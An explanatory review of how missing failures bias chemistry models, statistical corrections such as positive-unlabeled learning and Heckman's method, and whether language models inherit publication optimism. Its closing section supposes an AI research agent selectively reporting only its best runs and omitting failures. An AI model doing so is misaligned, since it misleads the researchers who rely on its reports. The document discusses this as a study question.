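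2. They built a reward model to judge whether a reaction with a given product looks like a success. It consists of a second language model, which turns each reaction into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier, which learns from known successes and failures where to draw the line between them.

3. The product model proposed products, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring products more likely.

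Their main test used reactions that attach a halogen atom, such as bromine, to one of several possible places on a ring of atoms. The model has to predict which one. The full training set contained 220 successes and 748 failures. To imitate a field where successes are rare, the team made a second version with all the failures but only 22 of the successes. They compared their method with fine-tuning on the successes alone, using five random splits of the data. The table shows how often each model's answer was correct on successful reactions it had not seen, with the standard deviation across splits in brackets.

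| Successes in training | Fine-tuning on successes only | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% (±1.0) | 58.6% (±1.8) |
| 220 | 68.5% (±1.4) | 63.2% (±1.6) |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning left the model's score unchanged at 54.9%. Reinforcement learning on those successes plus 748 failures raised it by 3.6 percentage points, or about six more correct answers on the 164-reaction test set. With 220 successes, fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning by 5.3 points. The additional 198 successes raised the fine-tuned model's score by almost 14 points, nearly four times the gain from reinforcement learning with 22 successes.

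One would expect this if a right answer carries more information than a wrong one. A success shows exactly where the halogen goes, while a failure rules out only one position.

The results also varied across the five splits. Both methods did worst on one split, where the reward model's classifier was only 64% accurate on test data. Fine-tuning did poorly on another split, where reinforcement learning did better. Toniato and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning is somewhat unstable and recommend choosing its settings by average performance over several splits.

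A bigger problem with treating this as evidence about failed experiments is that no chemist ran the 748 failures. The team generated them by moving the halogen in the correct product to a wrong position. This requires knowing the right position first, so a laboratory with only 22 successes couldn't have made this dataset. A chemist who found the halogen in an unexpected position would also have learned where it actually goes, giving the model a correct answer to train on.

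The comparison also changes both the data and the training method, so it doesn't isolate the value of the failures. A fairer test would give the reward model 748 uninformative failures and measure how much of the gain disappeared.

The team also tried their method on real results from HiTEA, a large high-throughput collection. They counted any yield above 1% as a success, a threshold they chose only to see whether the method could learn from such data. They first had to fine-tune the model because the new reactions differed so much from those in the patents. In the version with few successes, reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on the validation data, but the team also used that data to choose the best settings. On separate test data, where the correct product only had to appear among the model's ten best guesses, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.1%. With all the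 successes included, it rose from 87.7% to 89.1%.

The gain of 1.4 points is small, plausibly because HiTEA contains few failures that can be paired with a success. In the halogen dataset, each failure had a matching success with the same ingredients and a different product, whereas in HiTEA only 9 of 130 high-yielding products had a failed counterpart from identical starting materials. Most of the HiTEA failures were wells where little of the intended product formed, so they provided no alternative product for comparison.

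All these scores measure accuracy on reactions that worked. They show that training on failed reactions can help a model predict the right product, but not that it can predict when a reaction will produce nothing. Griffiths and colleagues worried that models would miss these failures.

### Which failures are worth recording

Real failures seem most useful when successes are scarce and the failures resemble reactions that work. Toniato and colleagues argue that the most informative failures lie near the boundary between success and failure. They think a model learns little from ingredients paired with a random, unrelated product, presumably because it would never have suggested that product. They state this as a premise and don't test it in their main experiments, but it fits the contrast between their two datasets.

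The cause of a failure matters too. Voinarovska and colleagues describe a proposal to sort unsuccessful experiments into three groups: those where the starting material is gone but no product appears, those where most of it remains unreacted, and those that the chemist did not carry out as planned. In the first group, the mixture may have been too reactive, and gentler conditions might work. In the second, the chemist may need harsher conditions. The third group gives no evidence for either change. A database that records all three as "0%" loses this information.

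Even a carefully recorded failure applies only to the conditions tested. In *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions* (2026), researchers used a model to rank 1,092 combinations of catalyst, base and solvent for each of 11 pairs of starting materials that had previously failed to react successfully. They then tested the top four combinations for each pair. Of the 44 reactions, 27 gave a yield above 10%, and 10 of the 11 pairs worked at least once.

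Six of those pairs had failed only once before, so some might have worked with almost any second attempt. The study describes no comparison with randomly chosen conditions or a chemist's picks for this test. Three pairs had failed under 24 different conditions, though, and at least two of them must have been among the ten successes. Labelling the successful pairs "unreactive" in a training set would have given a model false examples.

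High-throughput records have their own selection bias. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* (2026) draws on 66,000 experiments, mostly on difficult reactions that chemists submitted after their first attempts had failed. Chemists seldom submit reactions that work under routine conditions, so the data lack easy successes instead of the usual failures. A model trained on these records could underestimate how often ordinary conditions work, and according to the study, its own recommendations are likely to favour modern, more expensive catalysts.

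Robots can produce thousands of failures in a day, so the practical question is which experiments to run. *The rise of automated curiosity-driven discoveries in chemistry* (2023) notes that more data does not always improve a model, while choosing the most informative experiments usually does. Voinarovska and colleagues describe a demonstration on the Buchwald–Hartwig benchmark in which researchers repeatedly added the results that the model predicted with the least certainty to its training data. After training on only 10% of the dataset, the model could rank successes above failures with an AUC of 0.9.

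## Can missing failures be inferred from the successes?

A list of successes alone isn't enough to tell a good method from a popular one. But researchers often also have cases whose outcomes they don't know. For example, chemists can write down millions of unreported reactions, some of which would work. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier on both the known successes and these unlabeled cases.

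Medicine has the same problem as chemistry. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but usually omit the ones a patient doesn't have. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, so the lack of a diagnosis is weak evidence that a patient doesn't have the disease.

### From "reported" to "works"

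Let y = 1 mean that a reaction would work, and let s = 1 mean that it appears in the database as a success. Every other reaction has s = 0, whether it failed, went unreported or was never tried.

The simplest method treats the whole pool as failures and trains an ordinary classifier to separate it from the reported successes. This classifier estimates p(s=1 | x), the chance that a reaction is reported, when the chemist wants p(y=1 | x), the chance that it works. The two are related as follows:

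p(s=1 | x) = p(s=1 | y=1, x) × p(y=1 | x) + p(s=1 | y=0, x) × p(y=0 | x)

The second half is zero, because the database contains no failures. The usual next step is to assume that the reported successes are a random sample of all successes. Then p(s=1 | y=1, x) is the same number, c, for every reaction, and

**p(s=1 | x) = c × p(y=1 | x)**

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) introduced this result. If c is 20%, a type of reaction that works 60% of the time gets a score of 12%, and one that works 30% of the time gets 6%. The order is right, so a chemist who wants the ten most promising reactions can use the scores as they are. But to know whether a reaction is more likely to work than not, she has to divide its score by c.

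### Estimating c

The data alone do not determine c, the fraction of successes that are reported. Suppose 12% of the reactions in a dataset are reported successes. This could happen if 60% of the reactions work and chemists have reported a fifth of those, or if 20% work and chemists have reported three fifths. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that a missing label could mean that successes are rare or that people rarely report them.

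Methods that estimate c from the data therefore need another assumption. According to *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), they commonly assume that every case in some region of the data is a success. The share of cases reported in that region is then c. But if the best type of reaction works only 80% of the time and c is 20%, its reported share will be 16%. Dividing by 16% instead of 20% makes every probability a quarter too high.

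A safer option is to find out the outcomes of a small random sample. If a chemist runs 50 reactions drawn at random from the whole dataset and 30 work, the success rate is about 60%, so c is about 12 / 60, or 20%.

Missing failures also make it hard to test the classifier. Bekker and Davis explain that if the reported successes are a random sample of all successes, researchers can estimate the classifier's recall, the share of all successes it finds, from the share of reported successes it finds. To estimate its precision, the share of its predicted successes that are real, they also need to know c or the overall success rate.

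### When the reported successes are not a random sample

Suppose one type of reaction works 60% of the time and another works 30% of the time, but chemists report 20% of the first type's successes and 60% of the second's. The scores are then 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% and 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, so the worse reaction ranks higher, and dividing both scores by the same c doesn't change the order.

With 1,000 reactions of each type, the database would contain 120 successes of the first type and 180 of the second, leaving 480 and 120 unreported. The first type would make up 40% of the reported successes and 80% of the unreported ones. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) gives a similar example in which the assumption fails because reported and unreported successes contain different mixtures of subtypes.

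The assumption is especially hard to meet in chemistry because c covers both trying a reaction and reporting its success. For it to hold, chemists would have to try all workable reactions equally often, and they clearly don't. In the crystal study by Jia and colleagues, chemists strongly favoured a few ingredients that worked no better than the rest.

The ranking can still be correct under a weaker assumption. Bekker and Davis describe settings where successes that look more like failures are less likely to be labeled, just as doctors are more likely to miss a disease with few symptoms. If chemists reported 60% of the better reaction's successes and 20% of the worse one's, the classifier's scores would be 36% and 6%. The order would be right, but a twofold difference in success rates would look sixfold.

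*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) proposes a statistical test of the random-sample assumption. If the assumption holds, the reported successes should have the same mix of features as all successes. But nobody knows which cases in the pool are successes, so the test relies on an initial guess, and the guarantees for that step apply to an idealised scenario. A researcher who knew each success's chance of being reported could correct for the differences directly. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that current methods must either estimate those chances or make overly restrictive assumptions, and proposes a more general assumption.

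### Hiding known successes in the pool

Boser, Spies and Glorius, whose terms for the two biases in chemistry appeared earlier, use positive-unlabeled learning to find likely failures and then train a yield model on them. They adapted a technique that other researchers had developed for classifying text:

1. Take a random sample of the known successes, called spies, and hide them in the pool.

2. Train a classifier to distinguish the remaining known successes from the pool, spies included.

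3. Use the classifier to score every reaction in the pool.

4. Set a threshold just below the scores of most spies. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, 95% of the spies score above it.

5. Label every reaction below the threshold a "reliable negative", and discard the other reactions in the pool as undecided.

6. Train a model to predict yields from the known successes and the reliable negatives.

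The spies' scores show how the classifier scores successes labelled as unknown. If the spies resemble the other successes in the pool, few of those successes will fall below the threshold either. The method also needs enough known successes, because with 20 spies and a tolerance of 5%, a single unusual spy can determine the threshold.

Boser and colleagues tested this on high-throughput datasets in which every outcome was known. They kept only the successes from one part of the training data and hid the outcomes of the rest to make the pool. On the standard Buchwald–Hartwig benchmark, 91% of the reliable negatives were real failures (precision), and they included 66% of the failures in the pool (recall). So for every 100 failures in the pool, the method found 66 and mislabelled six or seven successes as failures.

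They then compared three yield models. The table gives the mean absolute error (the average gap between predicted and actual yield) in percentage points.

| Dataset | Successes only | Successes and inferred failures | All results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Buchwald–Hartwig benchmark (3,955 reactions) | 11.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Broader Buchwald–Hartwig set (11,328 reactions) | 27.9 | 12.3 | 7.05 |

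The inferred failures closed 61% of the gap between the worst and best models on the first dataset and 75% on the second. The gains were smaller on 779 nickel-catalysed reactions (47%) and 5,760 Suzuki couplings (33%), where the error fell by only 1.6 points. Boser and colleagues suspect that successes and failures looked more alike in the Suzuki data because the molecules were described in a generic way.

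The improvement on the broader dataset is large partly because the original model performed so poorly. More than 71% of those reactions were failures, and a model trained only on yields above 20% will rarely predict one near zero. Labeling the whole pool as failures would be right about 71% of the time, while the spy method raised this to as much as 97%. Training a yield model with the whole pool labeled as failures would show how much of the gain comes from the spies and how much comes from including some low yields in the training data.

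### Why the published literature is harder

The simulation was harsher than reality in that it removed every failure, while real databases contain a few, but it was much easier in other ways. The pool kept the natural mix of outcomes, so the simulation largely satisfied the assumption that known successes are a random sample of all successes, which the real literature violates.

The pool also came from the same experiments as the known successes and the test reactions, so chemists had already run every reaction in it, using ingredients they had chosen. Someone working from the literature has to build a pool of reactions that may never have been run. If that pool is full of unusual ingredients, the classifier can use them to separate the pool from the published successes, and it will then label reactions with unusual ingredients as failures. The spies don't prevent this, because they come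 from the published successes and their ingredients are just as familiar.

Boser and colleagues are optimistic about real chemistry because they expect very few randomly chosen combinations to work. If so, most of the reactions the method labels as failures would be failures, even if the classifier were poor. But the model might learn little from them if they are obvious failures that no chemist would have tried.

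### Learning from what chemists choose to publish

When chemists publish a new reaction, they usually include a table of the starting materials they used it on, with the yields. Gao, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of starting materials as information about reactivity in *Revealing the Relationship Between Publication Bias and Chemical Reactivity with Contrastive Learning*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2025. Chemists know a lot about which molecules are likely to react, so molecules they put in the same table should behave more alike, on average, than molecules from different tables.

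Gao and colleagues collected 6,919 tables covering 20,798 aryl halides, which are molecules with a halogen atom attached to an aromatic ring. They trained a neural network to represent each molecule as a list of 64 numbers. At each step, the network received two molecules from the same table and a third chosen at random from outside it. Training moved the first two closer together, depending on how similar their yields were, and pushed the third away. The third molecule therefore served as a negative example, although nobody had shown that it failed. The team acknowledges that some of these molecules would have worked.

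The resulting numbers helped predict properties that chemists associate with reactivity, such as the electric charge on the reacting atom, especially when there was little other data. In a test on the yields of 15 molecules, predictions based on these numbers had an R² of 0.51. An earlier model based on a single calculated property, electronegativity, had scored 0.57.

The yield result is weak evidence. The test set had only fifteen molecules, and the team had also used those molecules' yields to help choose the network's settings and decide when to stop training. They then reported the best score from several prediction methods. Across the thousands of tables in the training data, molecules with similar numbers did not necessarily have similar yields.

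Publication patterns seem to contain information about reactivity, but the network learns which molecules are similar without learning how often they fail. Some of the patterns may also reflect price or habit.

### Inventing failures

Researchers can also create negative examples, as Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues did with random combinations of reagents. Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Chemical Reaction Pretraining and Conditional Molecule Generation*, shuffled the reagents and secondary ingredients of successful reactions. They reasoned that swapping in ingredients from another reaction will probably make an already optimised reaction worse.

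Many failures made this way are easy to recognise, so they change a classifier very little. The standard training loss lowers a negative example's score with a force equal to p, the probability of success that the classifier currently gives it. The force is 0.5 when p is 50%, but 0.001, or 500 times weaker, when p is 0.1%. Near misses therefore matter more than absurd combinations, which the model would never have recommended.

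Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhancing chemical synthesis*, used a model to choose harder negative examples. Their first model predicts which reagents and solvents suit a reaction. When it gave a reagent or solvent a probability above 10% but the database had no record of it for that reaction, they added it as a negative example for a second model, which ranks complete sets of conditions.

The database has no record of anyone testing most of these conditions. In the training data, recorded conditions get a score of 2 × yield + 2, while the invented failures get 0. So a recorded reaction with zero yield ranks above every invented failure, including any that would have worked well. The final model's ten best suggestions included the recorded reagents and solvents 73% of the time. This measures agreement with what chemists chose, so it can't show whether the invented failures would actually have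 failed.

Harder negatives don't always help. Gao and colleagues restricted theirs to molecules with the same halogen as the first one, and separately limited the data to palladium-catalysed reactions. The same-halogen examples were harder for the network to separate, but neither change produced a meaningful improvement. The team suspected their network was too simple to benefit. Another possibility is that the harder examples included more successes mislabelled as failures. A model could learn more from the failure of an untested reaction that closely resembles a successful one, but such a reaction is also more likely to work.

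### A lender who never sees rejected applicants repay

In other fields, people see both successes and failures, but only for the cases they selected. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. This is called the selective-labels problem. The missing outcomes include successes, since some rejected applicants would have repaid.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 400 with low incomes and 600 with high incomes. The bank accepts 100 of the low-income applicants, and 70 of them repay. It accepts 500 of the high-income applicants, and 475 of them repay. The repayment rate among accepted applicants is 545 out of 600, or 91%.

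Importance weighting corrects this by making each accepted applicant also stand in for similar applicants the bank rejected. The bank accepted a quarter of the low-income applicants, so each one counts as four. It accepted five sixths of the high-income applicants, so each one counts as 1.2. The weighted repayments are 4 × 70 + 1.2 × 475 = 850, so the estimated repayment rate for all 1,000 applicants is 85%.

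The weighted estimate is right if accepted and rejected applicants with the same income are equally likely to repay. But suppose a loan officer also interviews applicants and rejects those who seem unreliable, without recording why. If only half of the 300 rejected low-income applicants would have repaid, rather than the 70% assumed in the weighting, the true repayment rate is 79%, and the bank can't detect the difference in its own data.

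Importance weighting also becomes unstable when the bank accepts very few applicants from some group. If it had accepted only 4 of the 400 low-income applicants, each would count 100 times, and one default would change the overall estimate by 10 percentage points. If it had accepted none, there would be no repayment data from that group to weight.

*Chemical property prediction under experimental biases* tested importance weighting and a newer method on standard collections of molecules, using four simulated kinds of selection bias. Both improved predictions on most tasks, but neither was stable enough. This may be partly because the features that determine whether chemists study a molecule can also help predict its properties, so a method that removes their influence discards useful information.

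### Heckman's correction

James Heckman's method tries to account for unrecorded reasons such as the loan officer's impression. It uses two equations, one for whether the bank accepts an applicant and one for the outcome, such as the amount repaid. Each equation includes a random term for unrecorded influences. If the officer is a good judge of character, the two terms are correlated, because whatever impressed her also makes people repay more.

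Among accepted applicants with recorded features x, the average outcome is then

x·β + ρσ × λ, where λ = φ(a) / Φ(a)

Here x·β is the average outcome for everyone with those features, accepted or not. ρ is the correlation between the two random terms, and σ measures how much outcomes vary for unrecorded reasons. Φ(a) is the applicant's chance of acceptance based on the recorded features, and φ(a) is the height of the normal curve at a.

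The bank first estimates each applicant's chance of acceptance, using data on both accepted and rejected applicants. It then calculates λ for each accepted applicant and fits a model that predicts the amount repaid from x and λ. Including λ separates the effect of selection from the effects of the recorded features.

λ is about 0.2 for an applicant with a 90% chance of acceptance and about 1.75 for one with a 10% chance. An applicant who got a loan despite a poor record probably impressed the officer a great deal, so the bank shouldn't expect others with the same poor record to repay as well.

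This correction depends on the random terms following a normal distribution, which the bank can't check for the people it rejected. It also works much better if something affects acceptance but not repayment, such as random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient officers. Without such a factor, λ depends only on the same features as the outcome, and the correction relies heavily on the exact shape of the normal curve.

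Heckman's method also requires the features of the rejected cases. A bank has its rejected applications, and the TESS archive has all of the program's survey experiments, published or not. A collection of journal articles doesn't describe unpublished experiments, so researchers can't use it to estimate the first equation.

### What no correction can recover

Without assumptions, the bank knows only that 545 people repaid and that it rejected 400 others. The true repayment rate is 54.5% if none of those 400 would have repaid and 94.5% if all of them would have. More accepted applicants of the same kind would not narrow this 40-point range, because the uncertainty comes entirely from the people the bank rejected. Importance weighting and Heckman's correction each produce a single number from the range by assuming something about those people.

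The bank could learn more by lending to a few of the rejected applicants. If it chose 40 of the 400 at random and 24 repaid, it would estimate that 60% of the rejected applicants would repay. The estimated repayment rate for all applicants would be 78.5%, give or take about 6 points. A chemist can do the same by running a few dozen reactions drawn at random from the pool, including the unpromising ones, and recording every result.

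## Do language models inherit the optimism of published research?

Language models learn from many scientific papers, most of which report success. Lee argues that the models will therefore overestimate how often experiments work. The argument holds only if models predict success too often and publication bias in their training text is the reason. If models are instead too optimistic because of how companies train them to answer questions, publishing more failed experiments may not help much.

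### Predicting clinical trials

Early tests seemed to show that language models were extremely optimistic. In *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) described trials to several language models and asked for a one-word prediction, "success" or "failure". They chose trials whose main data collection finished after each model's training data ended, so that the models couldn't recall the results. They also tested HINT, a neural network built to predict trial outcomes from the drug's chemical structure and the disease.

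| Model | Successful trials predicted to succeed (recall) | Failed trials predicted to fail (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 | 96.4% | 9.2% |
| HINT | 57.7% | 47.3% |

The paper's text gives different figures for GPT-4o, 93.1% and 21.4%. Both samples were small, with 54 trials for GPT-4 and 74 for GPT-4o. GPT-4's specificity of 5.9% matches spotting one of 17 failures.

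However, most of the trials did succeed (1,709 of 2,161, or 79%, in the paper's main breakdown of the data). Suppose a forecaster knows that rate but can't tell which trials will succeed. If she must answer "success" or "failure", her best answer is always "success". She would have perfect recall and zero specificity, even though her estimate of a 79% chance for each trial is calibrated. Her answers would be identical to those of someone who is certain that every trial will succeed.

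HINT had much higher specificity than GPT-4o, mainly because it predicted failure more often. It barely distinguished successful trials from failed ones, predicting success for 57.7% of the trials that succeeded and 52.7% of those that failed. GPT-4o's gap was about as small, at 91.3% against 85%.

The language models did worst on trials that stopped early, with accuracy between 2% and 11%. Jin and colleagues left these trials out of most of their analyses. Trials often stop for reasons such as slow recruitment or lost funding, which would be hard for anyone to foresee from a summary of the design.

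*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter test. Trial results often appear in a press release or conference abstract long before they reach the official registry, so the team searches the web for early mentions of the results and drops any trial where it finds one. Simple statistical models were competitive with language models on this test and sometimes beat them. This suggests that the language models are weak forecasters, but not that they are optimistic.

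### Forecasts from newer models

The best recent evidence comes from economics and is much more favourable to the models. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave six models the plans that researchers had registered for their experiments and asked for the expected size of each effect and a range of likely values. It then compared the answers with results that became public after each model's training cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

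The effects are measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ on the outcome. If test scores have an SD of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, had a median error of 0.053 SD on 862 questions. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

The forecasts show little sign of optimism, which would lead models to forecast larger effects than researchers find. Larger forecasts went with larger results, and the line of best fit between them had a slope of 0.86 for Astra. If that line predicts results from forecasts, when Astra forecast an effect 0.1 SD larger, the result was 0.086 SD larger on average, which is a mild exaggeration. The models also gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time for five of the models, and 65%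 of the time for GPT-5.1, the oldest.

This is good evidence that current models can forecast published results, but a model that had fully absorbed publication bias would also do well here. If economists leave out their disappointing results, optimistic forecasts will match the results that remain. Vivalt drew 14,103 questions from the registered plans and could match only 5,307 of them to a reported result. Many of the others were probably too detailed to be answered in any paper, but some may concern results that the researchers chose not to report. Experiments that never led to a public paper are missing. Most of the studies were publicly registered randomised trials, which should limit selective reporting but not eliminate it.

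Models do less well in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome.

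In Vivalt's data, by contrast, the models gave wider ranges for the effects that proved harder to predict. The two studies differ in subject, question format and models, so it isn't clear which difference matters. *SciPredict* is still a warning that a model with no bias towards predicting success can be useless for deciding which experiments to skip.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five frontier models predicted how much various ideas would change a system's score, and all five underestimated large changes. That looks like caution, since a forecaster who can't tell which ideas will matter does best by predicting a modest change for all of them.

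### Simulated participants who find too many effects

Some researchers ask a language model to play the participants in an experiment rather than predict its result. They give the model a short description of a person and one version of the materials, and it answers the survey questions as that person might. They then run the same statistical tests on these answers that they would run on human participants' answers.

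*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) retested 133 published marketing findings on 19,447 simulated participants, all played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The simulations reproduced 76% of the 111 main effects and 68% of all the findings, which implies that they reproduced only six or seven of the 22 interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. The original papers came out between January 2023 and May 2024, and this version of the model dates from June 2024, so some of the results may have been in its training data.

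A simulation that found an effect in every experiment would reproduce every positive finding, so a high replication rate is hard to interpret without also looking at experiments in which people showed no effect. Cui, Li and Zhou simulated 156 randomly chosen studies in psychology and management. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant result in its simulation would be no evidence that people would respond the same way.

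Some of those 83% may be real effects that the original studies were too small to detect. But at 80% power, a study misses only a fifth of real effects, so this probably doesn't account for most of them.

The extra effects would appear if simulated people answered too much alike, even if models had not learned from journals to expect every experiment to work. A significance test compares the difference between two groups with the variation within them. Suppose two groups of 100 people rate a product on a seven-point scale, and their averages differ by 0.1. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5, the difference is about half its standard error, which is far from significant. If the SD is only 0.3, the same difference is 2.4 times its standard error, which is significant.

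Low variation would also inflate effect sizes measured in standard deviations, from 0.07 to 0.33 in this example. Hullman and colleagues report that simulated effects were too large in the Cui study and in a separate set of 70 preregistered survey experiments, although the simulated effects correlated with the human ones.

The size of the exaggeration depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without a credibility label from an AI system. The label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for a small Google model, and 16.8% for a small Llama model, more than 50 times the human figure. Publication bias in the training text can't easily explain this spread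 unless the models learned from very different literatures. This was only one experiment, and the label had a real effect on people, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 would find effects that don't exist.

### Other reasons for overprediction

Models also overestimate success in areas where journals have little influence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Missing null results in journals are an unlikely cause, but public code may have its own reporting bias, since programmers tend to share the version that runs.

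The wording of the question can also matter. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. For 14 of the models, the total was too high by an average of 4 to 17 points. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was too low by an average of 5 and 8 points, respectively.

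Cho and Koshiyama add the probabilities a model gives for success and failure, subtract 100, and call a positive score optimism and a negative score pessimism. The formula doesn't support that interpretation, because swapping the two probabilities leaves the score unchanged. A model that put success at 30% and failure at 90% would score as optimistic. Their opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, would score as pessimistic.

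The totals show that most models give too high a probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. Most studies of optimism ask only about success, so this bias can look like optimism in their results. If a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to 110%, its estimate of success could be several points too high even if the model isn't optimistic. Asking about failure as well would reveal the bias.

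The same study compared 11 models before and after post-training, the stage in which companies teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The total fell in all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41. Both versions of each model share the same pretraining, so the scientific papers in the pretraining text can't account for the change. The figures for the two largest Llama models are less certain because about 40% of the answers before post-training were unusable.

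Agreeableness is another possible cause, since people who rate a chatbot's replies may prefer encouraging ones. Cho and Koshiyama changed the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or "your friend" and found almost no difference in the two models they tested. This doesn't rule out agreeableness, because encouragement that raised the chance of success and lowered the chance of failure by the same amount would leave the total unchanged.

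Psychologists have long found that people overestimate their chances of good outcomes. A model could therefore learn optimism from text written by people even if journals published every null result.

### How to test for publication bias as the cause

Lee proposes three tests but reports no data, and nobody seems to have published results from them. In the first, researchers would describe 200 to 500 completed clinical trials as they stood at the start and ask several models for each trial's probability of success, which is better than asking for a one-word answer. Lee expects the models to give high probabilities to trials that failed, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster who couldn't tell the trials apart would do the same, giving every failure 79% in a sample where 79% of trials succeed. It would be better to check whether the average prediction across all the trials exceeds the actual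 success rate.

Lee's second test would give the models records of related trials before they answer. One group of models would see no records, another only successes, another only failures, another both, and a final group both with an explanation of each failure. Lee predicts that successes alone will make the forecasts worse and that explained failures will help most. This result would be useful, but it wouldn't identify the cause of the optimism, because examples of failure would probably lower the predictions of any overoptimistic model, whatever the cause.

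The third test, suggested by Lee, addresses the cause more directly. It compares medical fields to see whether models make larger errors where publication bias is worse. But errors and bias could rise together even if the models had learned nothing from the literature. Suppose journals in every field report 90% positive results, and a model gives every trial an 80% chance of success. Where 60% of trials really succeed, the journals are 30 points too high and the model is 20 points too high. Where 40% succeed, the journals are 50 points too high and the model is 40 points too high. The errors are perfectly correlated because both depend on the true success rate. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing fields with similar true success rates but different amounts of missing data.

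An experiment like those in chemistry would be more convincing. Researchers could pretrain two small language models on the same text, adding unpublished null results for one and an equal amount of text about successes for the other, to rule out an effect of simply having more text. They would then give both models the same post-training and compare their forecasts. Trial registries already hold many of the null results needed.

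### The null result gap

Chauhan writes about "AI scientists", systems that use language models to search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. Such a system could treat a biased literature as settled knowledge and then add to it. Chauhan measures the bias with the null result gap described earlier, which is the literature's apparent success rate minus the true one. The estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery, 0.56 for psychology and 0.35 for cancer biology.

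Only part of each estimate comes from data. A large project repeated 100 psychology studies, and about 36% replicated. Chauhan subtracts this from an assumed 92% share of positive findings, which is close to what surveys of psychology journals report, to get a gap of 0.56. But some true effects fail to replicate by chance. If the repeat studies had 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a 36% replication rate would mean that about 41% of the hypotheses were true, and the gap would be 0.51.

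The drug-discovery figure of 0.60 is less exact. It draws on an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies, which succeeded for 11 of them, or 21%. Subtracting 21% from 92% gives 0.71, and Chauhan calls the published number a rough estimate. The 0.35 for cancer biology comes from another replication project, with no calculation shown. Both figures rest largely on laboratory research into cancer, so the difference between them probably reflects which studies each team chose and what it counted as success.

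Chauhan then estimates how much an AI scientist would amplify the gap, by multiplying three factors:

**1.4 (retrieval) × 1.3 (writing) × 1.2 (evaluation) = 2.18**

Chauhan chose all three numbers and describes them as first-order estimates, not measurements of a working system. Chauhan bases the 1.4 for retrieval partly on the finding by Franco and colleagues that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. The null result gap already includes this effect on which studies reach journals, so using it again for retrieval risks counting the same bias twice. For the 1.3 for writing, Chauhan cites research in which language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of their summaries. For the 1.2 for evaluation, Chauhan cites the tendency of models acting as judges to favour the first or the longer answer. Neither overgeneralising nor this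 tendency necessarily favours positive results.

Chauhan also tries smaller factors and gets totals of 1.52 and 1.33. But the definition doesn't allow any factor below 1, so the product can't represent a system that reduces the bias, as one that deliberately searched for failed replications might. The 2.18 total is best treated as an illustration of how small biases could compound.

### Selective reporting by AI research agents

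An AI agent that runs its own experiments could also create a new file drawer of unreported results. If it tests a useless method five times and reports only the best result, it has a 23% chance of reporting a false positive at the usual 5% threshold. With 20 tests, the chance is 64%. In machine learning, researchers often run the same method several times with different random settings. If the scores vary between runs with an SD of one point, reporting only the best of five runs will overstate the method's true average by about 1.2 points, and reporting only the best of 20 will overstate it by about 1.9 points.

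An agent that favoured its own ideas might be especially prone to leaving out failed runs. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* tested for such a preference by comparing each model's forecasts for its own ideas with the other models' forecasts for the same ideas. The average difference was 0.01 SD (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08), so any preference was small. But the models made these forecasts before there were any results to hide, so an agent whose developers reward it for impressive papers could still omit its failures.

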